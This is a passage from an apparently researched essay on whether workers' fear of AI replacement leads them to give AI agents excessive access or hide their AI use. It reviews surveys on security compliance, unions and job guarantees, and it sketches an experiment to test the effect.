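Withdrawal could lead to excessive access in another way. Someone who no longer cares much about the job may be glad to let an agent do as much of it as possible, which requires wide access, and has little interest in checking what the agent does. In the model, this is a negative c. Such a worker gives broad access because it is less trouble, and a threat of dismissal has less force if they already expect to go.

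Fear can also make workers use AI less, and a worker who refuses to use an agent can't give it too much access. Zillman cites research in which workers who feared becoming obsolete resisted new technology, sometimes causing expensive failures when employers introduced it. Seamans seems to recognise this problem at Mimecast, since he advises companies with sceptical staff to set smaller AI goals so that people don't fear for their jobs.

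Which reaction is more common may depend on how long the threat lasts. Zillman points out that fear of AI has no obvious end, because a worker who keeps their job this year could still lose it to AI next year. A threat with no clear end should make withdrawal more common, whereas an imminent round of layoffs is more likely to produce a rush to connect agents, like the burst of editing in the 2007 experiment.

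### How far does the comparison with accidents go?

The accident studies found a modest link between job insecurity and safety compliance. The link between job insecurity and giving an agent too much access could be larger or smaller, because data security differs from physical safety.

A worker who skips a safety step usually risks their own body, while a data leak mostly hurts the employer, its customers or its suppliers. Workers should therefore be more willing to risk a leak than an injury. In the model, the worker gains $3,100 from giving the agent broad access, so they accept the risk of a leak. If an incident also injured them, at a cost to them of $70,000, the 5% chance of injury would cost them $3,500 on average, and they would refuse.

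Giving an agent broad access is easy, which makes secure workers less careful too. Excessive access is probably more common than physical shortcuts, but the gap between secure and insecure workers need not be wider and could even be narrower. If nearly everyone in an office connects an agent to their whole mailbox because it is easy, fear of replacement can't raise the number much.

Some people are also more careful with others' safety than with their own. The purchasing employee may know the suppliers personally and feel worse about leaking their prices than a factory worker feels about bruising their own hand. But harm to strangers is easier to ignore, and a leak often harms people the worker will never meet.

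Excessive access is also harder to notice than an injury, which the worker knows about at once and nearby colleagues often see. An agent can have too much access for years without anyone noticing, and if data leaks, the employer may never find out which of many connections leaked it. This makes broad access more attractive. If the chance of tracing an incident fell from 40% to 10%, the insecure worker's chance of keeping the job would rise from 86.2% to 87.6%.

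Workers also learn less from access that causes no visible harm. A cut finger reminds a worker to use a machine's guard, but an employee whose agent has had full access to a mailbox for six months has seen only that replies go out on time, and may give the next agent even more access.

But an employer can check access after the fact, which it can't do for most physical behaviour. An administrator can often list the apps connected to a company account, including ones an employee added months ago, whereas a supervisor can't find out whether someone wore gloves last Tuesday. Regular checks could make workers more careful about access than about gloves. These checks work less well for agents that use a saved browser session.

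Access also lasts longer than a physical shortcut. A factory worker has to skip the safety step again on every shift, and may stop once the layoffs are over. An employee who connects an agent while worried about losing their job may forget to disconnect it, so even a brief period of insecurity could leave a company with lasting risks.

Rules about agent access are also often less clear than factory safety rules. Factories usually train people in safety procedures, and the workers in those studies could say whether they had followed them. Many employees have never heard a rule about what an agent may access, and METR clarified its rules on outside machines only after an attacker had stolen its key. Where no one knows the rule, workers will break it by accident whether or not they fear for their jobs, so a study will find a weaker link between fear and excessive access even if such access is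 widespread.

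## Does fear of replacement make workers hide AI use or take more risks with it?

Workers who fear that AI will cost them their jobs are more likely to hide their use of it, but so are workers who fear looking incompetent or uncreative. Weaker evidence suggests that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI are also more willing to break security rules. Hardly any of the research concerns agents. The security study predates them, and the studies of hidden AI use are about chatbots and tools for writing or design.

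### Willingness to break security rules

In *Technostress and its influence on employee information security policy compliance*, Nasirpouri Shadbad and Biros (2020) studied technostress, the stress of working with computers, by surveying 356 people whose jobs depend on technology. One part of technostress is techno-insecurity, the fear of losing one's job to automation or to people who know the technology better. This is close to fear of replacement, although the study came out before generative AI was common in offices.

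The survey recorded what people said they would do and did not observe their behavior. According to the fuller account in Nasirpouri Shadbad's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Employee Non-Malicious Intentional and Unintentional Information Security Misbehaviors*, each person read one of six short stories, chosen at random, about an employee who broke a security rule, for example by sharing a password, copying data to a USB stick or clicking a link without checking it. They then rated how likely they would be to do the same.

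People with more techno-insecurity were more willing to break the rule (a correlation of 0.22). At that correlation, about 57% of the more insecure half of a company's staff would be more willing to break it than the typical employee, compared with about 43% of the less insecure half. The accident studies found a slightly larger gap for safety compliance.

Even this modest link may not be due to fear. Techno-insecurity was almost indistinguishable from techno-complexity, the feeling that technology is too hard to learn (a correlation of 0.87). The dissertation reports that its scales passed a standard test of whether they measure different things, but passing would require a correlation below 0.73 between these two. Techno-complexity was also the better predictor of willingness to break rules (0.28). The published correlations imply that, among people who found technology equally complicated,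 there was almost no remaining link between insecurity and rule-breaking.

The two scales are too similar for any calculation to reliably separate them. Someone who struggles with the software may fear for their job for that reason, but they may also break security rules simply because they don't understand them.

Work experience could also explain some of the link. More experienced workers had less technostress and were less willing to break the rules, and the main analysis didn't adjust for experience.

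Once the study's analysis included technostress, people who felt exhausted by technology were no more willing to break rules than anyone else. This counts against the explanation that fear wears people out until they stop bothering with security. Nasirpouri Shadbad suggests that workers who fear for their jobs feel less committed to their employer, which would fit the glass factory results, where committed workers behaved more safely.

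Most of the earlier security research the dissertation cites is about stress caused by security rules that are too numerous, too complicated or always changing. That research can't show whether fear of losing a job has the same effect.

### Why people say they hide AI use

In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 44% said they had broken their employer's AI rules and 61% said they had avoided revealing that they used AI. These figures don't show whether people who feared for their jobs were more likely to do either.

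In a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti, 36% of people who hid their AI use said they did so because they liked having a secret advantage, and 30% said they feared for their jobs.

Fear doesn't necessarily cause about a third of all hiding, because it may be just as common among people who are open about using AI. If 30% of them also fear for their jobs, fear might make no difference to whether people hide their use. People also don't always know why they do things, and some may rather admit to fear than to breaking a rule for convenience.

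The two reasons in Ivanti's survey may also overlap. A purchasing employee who expects the company to keep only its three fastest buyers has a strong motive to want a secret advantage over the others. They might give that advantage as their reason for hiding the agent, even though they would not have hidden it if their job had been secure.

### Hidden AI use in marketing

A better approach is to measure fear and hiding separately and see whether they go together. *Why Hide AI Use?* (Mizrak and Karakaya, 2026) did this with 635 marketing employees who used AI at work. In November 2025, they answered questions about their fears, their managers and their employer's AI rules. About six weeks later, in January 2026, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I avoid telling my manager when I use AI tools for marketing-related tasks." The average answer was 3.92 on a scale from 1 to 7,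 just below the midpoint.

The job insecurity questions were specifically about AI, so they measured fear of replacement. Employees who feared replacement more also hid their AI use more, with a correlation of 0.51. This correlation is about twice as strong as the one between job insecurity and safety compliance.

Several other factors predicted hiding about as well. The researchers also trained a model to predict each person's hiding from the November answers, and measured how much each factor changed its predictions on average.

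| Measured in November | Correlation with hiding in January | Average effect on the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that AI use makes one look uncreative | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Fear of being judged for using AI | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Job insecurity because of AI | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Clear AI policy | −0.46 | 0.16 |
| Trust in management | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| Feeling safe to discuss AI in the team | −0.43 | 0.08 |
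| Confidence in using AI | −0.39 | 0.05 |

Job insecurity ranks third by correlation but only sixth of eight in the model. The lower rank probably understates its importance. One statement used to measure anxiety about AI was "I feel anxious when I think about how AI may change marketing jobs", which is close to fear of replacement. When two measures overlap, a model may attribute most of their shared predictive power to one of them.

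The ranking also depends on the method. In a simple linear regression calculated from the study's correlations, job insecurity ranks about equal with unclear policy and anxiety about AI, but still below fear of looking uncreative and fear of being judged.

Fear of being judged has an advantage as a predictor of hiding AI use, because the questions that measure it are partly about hiding. Someone who worries about what others would think "if they know I use AI at work" already has a reason to hide it. Job insecurity is less directly related to hiding, so its correlation of 0.51 is more informative.

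Fear of replacement may also lead to hiding by making employees more afraid of being judged, since an employee who expects layoffs has more to lose if a manager decides that AI is doing the creative part of the job. If so, comparing only employees who are equally afraid of being judged would remove part of the effect of job insecurity. The study's figures imply that job insecurity and hiding would still correlate at about 0.36 among such employees.

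Fear of replacement isn't necessary for hiding, however. Some employees with very high hiding scores rated their job insecurity at only about 2 out of 7. Three combinations of answers reliably went with a lot of hiding, and all three included anxiety about AI, fear of being judged and low trust in management. Only two included job insecurity, and the combination without it fitted the most employees.

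The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, so the sample may not represent marketing staff in general. Marketing also depends on seeming original. An accounts clerk may worry less about looking uncreative, so job insecurity could matter relatively more in that job.

### Hidden AI use in consulting

Mizrak, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, surveyed 564 employees of consulting and professional-service firms in Türkiye. About 31% scored at or above the midpoint of the scale for hiding AI use. The two strongest predictors of hiding were anxiety about disclosing AI use (a correlation of 0.47) and fear of seeming less competent (0.44). The study didn't measure job insecurity.

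Anxiety about disclosure explains little about why workers hide AI use, since people who dread telling their manager something usually avoid doing so. Fear of seeming incompetent explains more. A consultant who sells expertise may worry that a client or manager will ask what they are paying for. This worry could easily become a fear of losing the job, but a consultant with a very secure job might also hide AI use out of pride.

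Consultants who use AI more have more to hide, so the researchers repeated their predictions among frequent users only. The predictions worked about as well, which suggests that the results aren't simply due to differences in how much people use AI.

The marketing and consulting studies share a lead author and a similar approach, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Both also rely on self-reports, which may miss some of the hiding, as in the surveys about unreported accidents.

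The studies are also about hiding that AI helped with work. At the purchasing department, that would mean not mentioning that an agent drafted the replies. An employee willing to hide that might still be unwilling to hide the misplaced price list, which is more serious.

### Access to agents

None of these studies collected data on which files or accounts the workers' AI tools could access, and the experiments on permission requests didn't measure fear of replacement. The evidence about fear and the evidence about access therefore come from different people, so combining them takes some guesswork.

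Password sharing is perhaps the closest thing in the technostress study to giving an agent access to an account. An employee who shares a password lets someone else act with all the privileges of their account, much as the purchasing employee did with the agent. Of the six kinds of rule-breaking, people were most willing to share a password, rating their likelihood of doing so at 3.42 on average, compared with 2.31 for clicking on an unchecked link. But only about 60 people read each story, too few to show reliably whether insecure workers were especially willing to share passwords.

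When crowds of people in China rushed to install OpenClaw in March 2026, some reportedly feared being left out of the job market if they didn't learn to use it. Fear seems to have driven these people to adopt an agent, and any of them who kept the default settings would have given it a lot of access.

However, the crowds included students and retirees. Retirees have no job to lose, so they presumably came because they were curious, their friends were talking about it, or they wanted help with everyday tasks. Some of the office workers probably came for similar reasons. Students may well fear for their careers, but they have no employer whose files an agent could expose.

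The risk also depends on where people installed the program and what they connected it to. An office worker who tries OpenClaw on an old laptop at home, with a new email account, is learning a skill at little risk to their employer. The same person would create a much bigger risk by connecting it to a work mailbox. The size of the crowds doesn't show how many people did that.

### Workers who avoid AI or hold back

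Fear of replacement can also lead people to do less. Fan and Wang (2026), in *Job Replacement Anxiety and Approach-Avoidance Job Crafting*, surveyed 583 Chinese employees three times about how they changed their jobs. Employees can expand a job by taking on new tasks or learning new skills, or shrink it by cutting back on demanding tasks or avoiding uncertain ones.

Employees who were more anxious about AI replacing them did more to shrink their jobs (a correlation of 0.44), but anxiety had almost no overall correlation with expanding their jobs (0.04).

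The researchers think the second result combines two opposing reactions. Anxious employees were less focused on growth and achievement, and employees with less of this focus expanded their jobs less. Among employees equally focused on growth, the more anxious ones expanded their jobs slightly more, perhaps to make themselves harder to replace. In the study's model these effects were −0.23 and +0.16, and their sum was too small to distinguish from zero.

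The positive effect is uncertain because focus on growth and job expansion were very closely related (0.79). The two measures may capture much the same thing, so holding one constant while studying the other can produce misleading results. The link between anxiety and shrinking the job is more secure because it appears without this adjustment.

It isn't obvious what this means for agents. An anxious employee who avoids uncertain tasks may also avoid an unfamiliar agent, so they never give it access to anything. But they could instead shrink their job by handing the demanding tasks to an agent. The survey didn't ask about either behavior.

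Employees who understood AI better reacted less strongly to the anxiety. Its discouraging effect on job expansion was −0.33 among those with low AI literacy and −0.13 among those with high AI literacy. If the same pattern holds for the use of AI agents, fear would deter the least AI-literate workers most, while more literate workers would be more likely to connect an agent despite it.

Workers may also hide what they know from one another. *From Synergy to Strain* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 348 employees of knowledge-intensive companies in China three times. Employees with more job insecurity did more knowledge hiding, which means deliberately withholding information a colleague has asked for, such as by pretending not to know it.

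A purchasing employee who has worked out how to make an agent handle supplier emails might keep the method from the other buyers. This has a similar effect to hiding it from the employer, because colleagues who could have warned that the agent had access to too many folders never see how it is set up.

Other workers may harm the company on purpose. *Assist me or replace me?* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 Chinese employees in sales, manufacturing, logistics and other industries. Those who believed more strongly that AI would damage their careers reported more counterproductive behaviour towards their employer (coefficient 0.448), which includes sabotage and deliberately poor work. Exhaustion and a feeling that the company was no longer meeting its obligations to them accounted for about a third of the link.

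In Probst's 2007 survey, by contrast, insecure employees reported fewer counterproductive behaviours. One possible reason for the difference is that people can blame their employer for buying software that might replace them, but often can't blame it for a recession.

Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, asked about sabotage more directly in a 2026 survey. Of the employees who admitted sabotaging their company's AI efforts, 30% said they did so because they feared for their jobs. Writer has an interest in treating resistance to AI as a problem for companies to solve. As with Ivanti's figure, a comparison with employees who hadn't sabotaged anything would be more useful.

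Sabotage and excessive access are different risks, and reducing one may increase the other. If a manager responds to sabotage by requiring everyone to use the company's agent, frightened employees may try to show effort by connecting it to everything they can.

### Other explanations

Workers who fear replacement differ from their colleagues in other ways, and any of these differences could explain why they hide AI use or break rules.

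Deadlines may lead an overloaded employee to skip a security step whether or not their job is safe. Most of the employees BlackFog surveyed thought unapproved tools were worth the risk if they saved time. But in the technostress study, people who felt that technology made them work more and faster were hardly more willing to break security rules (a correlation of 0.04). Feeling overloaded in general is different from facing a deadline, so this is only weak evidence against deadlines as an explanation. It does suggest that a heavy workload doesn't explain the link between techno-insecurity and rule-breaking.

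In the consulting study, employees hid AI use more when their firm's own tools were inadequate (a correlation of −0.28 between tool quality and hiding). Someone whose approved chatbot can't read a spreadsheet may turn to an unapproved one that can, and hide it. This reason for hiding doesn't involve fear of replacement, although a company that neglects its software may also be short of money and cutting staff.

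In both studies of hiding, employees hid AI use less when their employer's AI policy was clear. About 44% of the consultants said their firm had a formal AI policy, 33% said it had none, and 23% didn't know. In the consulting study's main model, unclear rules and poor tools each had about half as much influence on hiding as anxiety about disclosure. Unclear rules may have a stronger effect on workers who fear for their jobs, because they are more likely to assume they would be refused permission. The marketing employees who found the rules unclear tended to feel less secure (−0.30).

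**Curiosity.** Some people install an agent to see what it can do. They may grant every permission it asks for, because limits would keep them from seeing everything it can do. Retirees joined the OpenClaw crowds, which suggests that curiosity is enough to draw people who have no job to lose.

The top executives in BlackFog's survey may have been more tolerant of AI risks because they are used to making exceptions for themselves and fewer people check what they do. Executives also tend to have access to more sensitive files, so a confident executive using an agent could be a greater danger to the company than a junior employee who fears being replaced.

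These explanations could hide a real effect of fear as well as create a false one. If confident executives and frightened clerks both freely give agents access, a survey that combines the two groups might find no link between fear and access. Comparing people at the same level, with the same tools and workload, would be more informative.

### Does AI use cause the fear?

Using the agent may have caused the purchasing employee's fear. They may have started to worry only when the agent took one evening to clear a backlog that would have taken them two weeks.

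Using agents can make employees fear for their jobs, which can make it look as though fear causes use. Take 200 employees, half of whom use agents. Suppose 40% of the users fear for their jobs, compared with 20% of the others, because the users have seen what an agent can do. Suppose also that fear has no effect on who uses one. A survey would show that 67% of the frightened employees use agents, but only 43% of the rest. Researchers could easily conclude that fear makes people use agents.

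There is evidence that AI use raises fear of replacement. In the survey by Li and colleagues, employees who worked more closely with AI felt less secure in their jobs, and this insecurity was associated with more knowledge hiding. The effect was weaker among employees who trusted AI. The Gallup panel study's finding about frequent AI users is consistent with this evidence.

Hiding AI use may also cause fear. An employee who has kept an agent secret for six months has to worry about being found out and what the manager will think of all the work it did. When Mizrak and colleagues reversed their model, so that hiding led to fear of disclosure and of seeming incompetent, those links were also significant. They surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell which came first.

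The marketing study does better because it measured fear about six weeks before it measured hiding. However, it didn't measure hiding in November. Employees who were already hiding their AI use then, and felt insecure because of it, would probably still have been hiding it in January.

Fear and AI use could also reinforce each other. A worried employee connects an agent to keep up, sees how much of the job it can do, and becomes more worried. They then have more reason to rely on the agent and to keep it secret. If so, whether more job security would break the cycle may matter more than which came first.

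### How to test the effect on access

An experiment could test whether fear of replacement changes how much access people give an agent. Researchers could adapt Probst's simulated jobs by hiring office workers for a few days to answer suppliers' emails with an agent's help. Each worker would set up the agent, choosing which folders it could open and whether it could send messages without approval. Researchers would count anything beyond access to one folder and permission to save drafts as excessive.

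The researchers would assign workers at random to one of four groups:

1. Workers with a secure job and a comfortable deadline.
2. Workers with a secure job and a tight deadline.
3. Workers with a tight deadline who learn that an AI system will replace half of them, starting with the slowest.
4. Workers who face the same deadline and threat, but learn that careless use of the agent will also count against them.

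Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of fear from that of time pressure, and comparing the third and fourth would test whether the effect of fear depends on what the employer rewards. Everyone would have the same tools and rules, and random assignment would spread curious people evenly across the groups. The threat would come before the workers set up the agent, so the agent couldn't have caused the fear.

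Partway through, the agent would attach one supplier's price list to a draft for a competitor. The researchers could then see who noticed the mistake and who reported it. This would test whether workers hide a near miss, as well as testing access.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 50% of secure workers gave broad access and the threat raised that to 60%, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the threat raised the rate from 85% to 90%, they would need about 680 in each group. Earlier studies of permission requests suggest that a starting rate that high is quite possible.

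As in Probst's experiments, participants would have less at stake than in a real job, so researchers would also need evidence from workplaces. Before a company introduced an agent, an independent team could survey its staff about job insecurity. Over the following months, the team would compare the answers with records of what each employee connected to the agent, without showing the company any individual results. Employees who knew about the monitoring might be more careful than usual, and the most frightened might refuse to take part. Both would probably make the effect of fear look smaller than it is.

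## Would secure jobs, worker representation or better management reduce the risk?

If fear of replacement leads some workers to give agents too much access or to hide their use of them, better managers, job guarantees and unions might help by making workers less afraid. Researchers have studied how management relates to fear and how unions relate to accidents, but none of the studies in this section measured how people use agents.

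Even a large drop in fear might only slightly reduce the share of workers who give agents too much access. Suppose a quarter of a company's staff fear replacement, and 60% of them give an agent too much access, compared with 50% of everyone else. The total is then 52.5% of staff. If better management cut the share who fear replacement from 25% to 15%, the total would fall to 51.5%. Reducing fear might do more to reduce hidden AI use, since the marketing study found a fairly strong link between the two.

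### Managers and the fear of replacement

In four waves between 2023 and early 2026, Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of employed US adults how likely technology was to eliminate their job within five years. Makridis found that in most waves, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to say that losing their job this way was very likely as people who used it a few times a month or year. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (2026), which covers more than 30,000 employees from the same panel, reports that the share of frequent users rose from under 10% to over 27%.

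Good management was associated with much less fear among frequent users, but with little difference among infrequent users. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points smaller among workers who felt most respected, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt their organisation cared about their well-being. For example, if frequent use were associated with 12 points more fear among workers who didn't feel cared for, it would be associated with only about one point more among those who did.

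The exact sizes are uncertain. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), the working paper behind the article, estimates the second reduction at up to 9.0 points and the link between frequent use and fear at about 3 to 12.9 points.

These results come from comparing each worker's answers with their own earlier ones. This rules out lasting differences between workers, such as the type of job and, usually, pessimism. Pessimists may both expect to lose their jobs and think that their managers don't respect them, so a survey that compared them with optimists could link disrespect to fear even if management had no effect. Makridis also allowed for trends in each industry and occupation.

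The method can't rule out the influence of things that change for a worker between waves. When a company announces layoffs, its staff may feel less respected and more afraid, without one causing the other. The fear may also come first, since someone who starts to expect dismissal may decide the company doesn't care about them.

When workers became afraid of losing their jobs, they also became less engaged (by 0.20 standard deviations) and more burnt out (0.18), and were 4.1 points more likely to be looking for another job. The study didn't measure what they let AI access, whether they had approval or whether they hid their use of it.

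Fu and Zhang (2026) surveyed 411 employees for *The impact of artificial intelligence application on employees' job insecurity*. Moderate AI use was associated with less job insecurity and heavy use with more, but the increase with heavy use was smaller among employees whose leaders inspired them and gave them individual attention. All the answers were self-reported.

Managers can also give people more control over their work. *Perceived Control as an Antidote to the Negative Effects of Layoffs* (Brockner, Spreitzer and colleagues, 2004) reports two field studies of employees who had kept their jobs after layoffs. Layoffs did less damage to the commitment of employees who felt in control, and a threatening atmosphere afterwards did less damage to their performance. Neither study measured safety.

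Support could also backfire if layoffs come anyway, since excuses for breaking safety rules rose most with job insecurity among the workers who felt most supported.

### Promises not to lay people off

In the earlier model, a job guarantee would remove the insecure worker's main reason for giving an agent broad access. But a guarantee works only if the worker believes it, and recent guarantees differ a lot in how much they promise.

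A 2026 memorandum at Eastern Illinois University, reproduced in a toolkit from the teachers' union AFT (2026), bars layoffs of union-represented staff "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools". The word "direct" may still allow layoffs that AI contributes to indirectly. If AI lets five people do the work of seven, and a year later the university cuts two posts during a budget shortfall, it could blame the budget, and the union would have to show that AI was the real cause.

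A bookshop in Washington, D.C., has agreed to a broader clause that allows AI to enhance employees' work but not to replace or displace human labour. The contract covers seven people, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026).

A guarantee against layoffs for any reason avoids disputes over whether AI caused them. The German chemicals company BASF has ruled out forced redundancies from 2026 to 2028 at its Ludwigshafen site, which employs more than 30,000 people, People Matters reports. The deal would protect a worker whom AI had made unnecessary, although it isn't about AI. It could run for two more years if BASF meets profitability targets, so workers would lose the extension when profits are poor, when they are most likely to need it.

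Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer and care provider, has a much older guarantee against layoffs. For *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed Kaiser's 2025 talks on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its workers. An agreement from the early years of Kaiser's partnership with its unions, which began in 1997, protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. The agreement stayed in force while Kaiser introduced electronic medical records and still applies, which gives workers more reason to trust it.

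Negotiators at Kaiser spent little time on job security because the existing contract already included a guarantee against layoffs. But at a conference before the talks, some participants clearly feared that AI would take their jobs. Union negotiators also worried about surveillance and loss of autonomy, which the guarantee doesn't prevent. Without comparing Kaiser to a similar employer that has no guarantee, we can't tell how much the guarantee reduced workers' fear.

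An employer may be tempted to promise job security while it needs workers' help to introduce AI, then break the promise once it no longer needs that help. A contract that a union can enforce makes this harder. Kaiser's wage talks went badly, with a five-day strike in October 2025 and a four-week strike by one union early in 2026. Kaiser then pulled out of national bargaining, but it still put the AI agreement into every local contract.

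### Retraining and a share of the gains

Other employers promise to retrain people. In March 2025 the Bank of Ireland agreed with the Financial Services Union to put retraining ahead of layoffs, according to Partnership on AI's *How banking sector workers in Ireland won AI protections*. The agreement still allows layoffs, and the case study concludes that broad agreements like this one need strong enforcement to succeed.

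TechRadar's *Half of workers worry AI will still take their job* (2026) reports data from the British union GMB showing that 48% of UK workers worry that AI will take their job. A worker quoted by the union wants a law that protects jobs or guarantees retraining or redeployment when change is unavoidable. Retraining would reassure workers only if they expected to finish it in time and find a job afterwards. Some of Kaiser's negotiators thought its training fund was good for long-term careers but not enough for workers who had to adapt quickly.

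Sharing the gains from AI could give workers a reason to reveal how they use it. *The question behind AI panic* (Trattner, 2026) compares them to factory workers a century ago who were paid a fixed amount per item. When workers found a way to make more items, some employers cut that amount, so workers learned to hide how fast they could go. Trattner cites a survey by the AI company Glean in which 36% of the workers who said AI had improved their output and its quality also said they hid how much it helped.

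On October 2, 2026, Norway's government and eight employer and union organisations signed an agreement that the gains from AI should benefit workers as well as businesses and society. The agreement runs through 2029 but, as Trattner notes, it is a statement of intent and guarantees nobody a pay rise or a share of the savings. Kaiser has a more concrete scheme that pays bonuses across the workforce when savings and efficiency targets are met. That scheme predates the AI agreement and isn't specific to AI.

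Such bonuses could make workers less likely to hide their use of agents but more likely to give agents too much access. In the earlier model, a secure worker with $50,000 at stake lost about $980 by giving an agent broad access. If the agent produced extra work worth $40,000 and the worker received a tenth of it, the worker would gain about $3,000 overall. The employer would at least be more likely to know about the agent, and could make the bonus depend on keeping access narrow.

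### Would secure workers be careless?

Most studies found that workers with secure jobs follow safety rules more. But a worker who can't lose their job might have little reason to be careful, and there is some evidence for this from the glass factory. Among equally committed workers there, those with more secure jobs tended to behave less safely, though that result was shaky.

The effect of a job guarantee depends on what it covers. If it rules out only redundancies, the employer can still dismiss a worker for breaking security rules, so the worker still faces an expected loss of $980 from being careless. If it also made such dismissals so difficult that only one traced incident in five led to one, the expected loss would fall to about $200, which many people would accept to avoid talking to the IT department.

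With or without such protection, a job guarantee leaves convenience untouched as a motive.

### Unions and accidents

Unions could make workers less afraid to report an accident, because an employer can't easily dismiss someone a union will defend. Unions also train workers, inspect workplaces and press employers to fix hazards. Studies of unions and accidents measure these effects together, so they can't show how much of the combined effect is due to job security.

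Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union mines among 2,645 underground US coal mines between 1993 and 2010. She separated injuries that are hard to hide from those that are easier to hide or dispute. The table shows how union mines differed from non-union mines after she allowed for mine size, age, productivity and other factors.

| Reported by the mine | Difference at union mines |
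|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as repetitive-motion injuries | 35% more |
| All injuries | 15% more |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | 65% fewer |

The estimate of the difference in deaths is imprecise, with a plausible range of 29% to 83%, compared with 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries. The increase in all injuries was no longer clear when Morantz added confidential data on the mines.

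Unions can reduce serious injuries while increasing reports of minor ones. If union miners report a larger share of their minor injuries, a union mine can be safer than a non-union one and still record more of them. As in the research on recessions, deaths are a better measure of danger than reported minor injuries. Morantz notes that non-union miners may not report injuries for fear of reprisal, but also that some unions may encourage exaggerated claims.

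The union and non-union mines may have differed in ways Morantz couldn't measure, such as the experience of their miners. Only about 6% of the mines changed union status, and these were too few and too unusual for a good before-and-after comparison. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make the real benefit of unions larger than the measured one.

*Does 'right to work' imperil the right to health?* (Zoorob, 2018) used changes in the law to better estimate the effect of union membership on workplace deaths. "Right-to-work" laws ban contracts that require workers to join a union. In data from all 50 US states between 1992 and 2016, these laws lowered union membership by 2.85 percentage points, and each point lost this way was associated with about 5% more workplace deaths. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 14%, though the published margin of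 error runs from about 2% to 26%.

This assumes that the laws affect deaths only by weakening unions. A state that passes such a law may also become more lenient towards employers in other ways, although Zoorob adjusted for how left-wing each state's policies were and for its mix of industries.

The safety magazine ISHN quotes a critic who says that non-fatal injuries fell by 17% in Michigan and 18.6% in Indiana after both states passed right-to-work laws in 2012. Deaths rose in both states. This pattern would appear if workers reported fewer of their injuries, but two states are weak evidence, and non-fatal injuries may have fallen because work became safer.

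Other studies are less favourable to unions. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) compared workplaces where a vote to unionise narrowly passed with those where it narrowly failed. Since chance largely decides a close vote, the two groups should be alike in other ways. Unionisation had no detectable effect on the average accident rate, although it lowered rates at the safer end of the range. More honest reporting of accidents could have hidden a real improvement, but the average result doesn't show that it did. Union members also have more non-fatal injuries than non-members. Donado compared the same people over time, which removed about 40% of this gap, but he still found no evidence that unions reduce such injuries.

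There is better evidence that unions bring problems to outsiders' attention. In another study of close union votes, Sojourner and Yang (2015) found that unionised workplaces had more government safety inspections, more violations cited and higher penalties. Research described in The American Prospect (2023) found that unions make employers more likely to obey a law requiring them to report injury figures to the regulator.

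If unions affected AI incidents in the same way, employers would hear about more near misses like the misplaced price list. But unlike a mine safety committee, which can inspect a roof, union representatives in an office usually can't see which folders a colleague's agent can open.

### What recent agreements say about AI

Most of the reported AI clauses cover tools that management introduces. The NewsGuild, a union for journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI terms, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). At Politico, reporters took management to arbitration after it introduced inaccurate AI tools without the union's permission, and management withdrew them. Microsoft's video game company ZeniMax must notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools.

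These clauses could make workers less afraid of what their employer is planning, but the clauses wouldn't apply to the purchasing employee, who brought in the agent without telling anyone. Kochan and colleagues recommend that Kaiser and its unions agree on guidelines for such "shadow use", and consider this urgent because of the risk to patients' privacy.

The Kaiser agreement sets up a task force of five managers and five union representatives, and calls for more than 3,500 existing teams of front-line staff and managers to suggest uses for AI. A worker who can propose an agent openly has less need to connect one in secret. During the talks, union negotiators repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and management replied that this might not be feasible. If so, Kaiser probably knows even less about the tools workers use without approval.

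Kaiser promises to give staff timely notice when it introduces AI that monitors their productivity or performance. Union negotiators had worried that such systems could lead to employees being disciplined without knowing how the systems work. Kochan and colleagues note that the agreement sets no clear, enforceable limits. The Bank of Ireland went further and agreed not to use AI in employment decisions, so its staff have less reason to fear losing their jobs because software rates them as too slow.

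A strict limit on monitoring could also stop a company from checking what agents can access. An agreement could allow those checks but forbid managers from using the results to measure how fast employees work. The reported terms don't make this distinction, and they don't cover how an employer may discipline someone for connecting an unapproved agent.

In several European countries, employers must consult a works council, which represents the staff, before introducing new technology. This gives workers a say earlier than most American contracts do. But the accident studies above are about American unions, so they show little about works councils.

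### Cost and flexibility

Job guarantees can be expensive. If a company keeps ten buyers it no longer needs, at $60,000 a year each, it spends $600,000 a year. In the earlier model, one worker's broad access exposed the employer to an expected loss of $25,000. If that is also a yearly figure, the guarantee would have to stop 24 workers from giving agents broad access before it covered its cost. If it changed the behaviour of only one frightened worker in ten, the company would need 240 frightened workers to reach that number. Few employers would offer a guarantee solely to reduce this security risk, although it might also improve engagement and reduce turnover.

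Kaiser's managers were more concerned about speed, saying AI was moving too fast for slow decisions. They also said some choices involved confidential information or specialised knowledge. One manager warned that a duty to involve workers from the "inception" of every project would lead to constant grievances, because ideas and trials start in many places at once. Some managers privately saw little value in Kaiser's existing joint committees. Union negotiators replied that leaving workers out also causes delays when a tool turns out not to fit the work.

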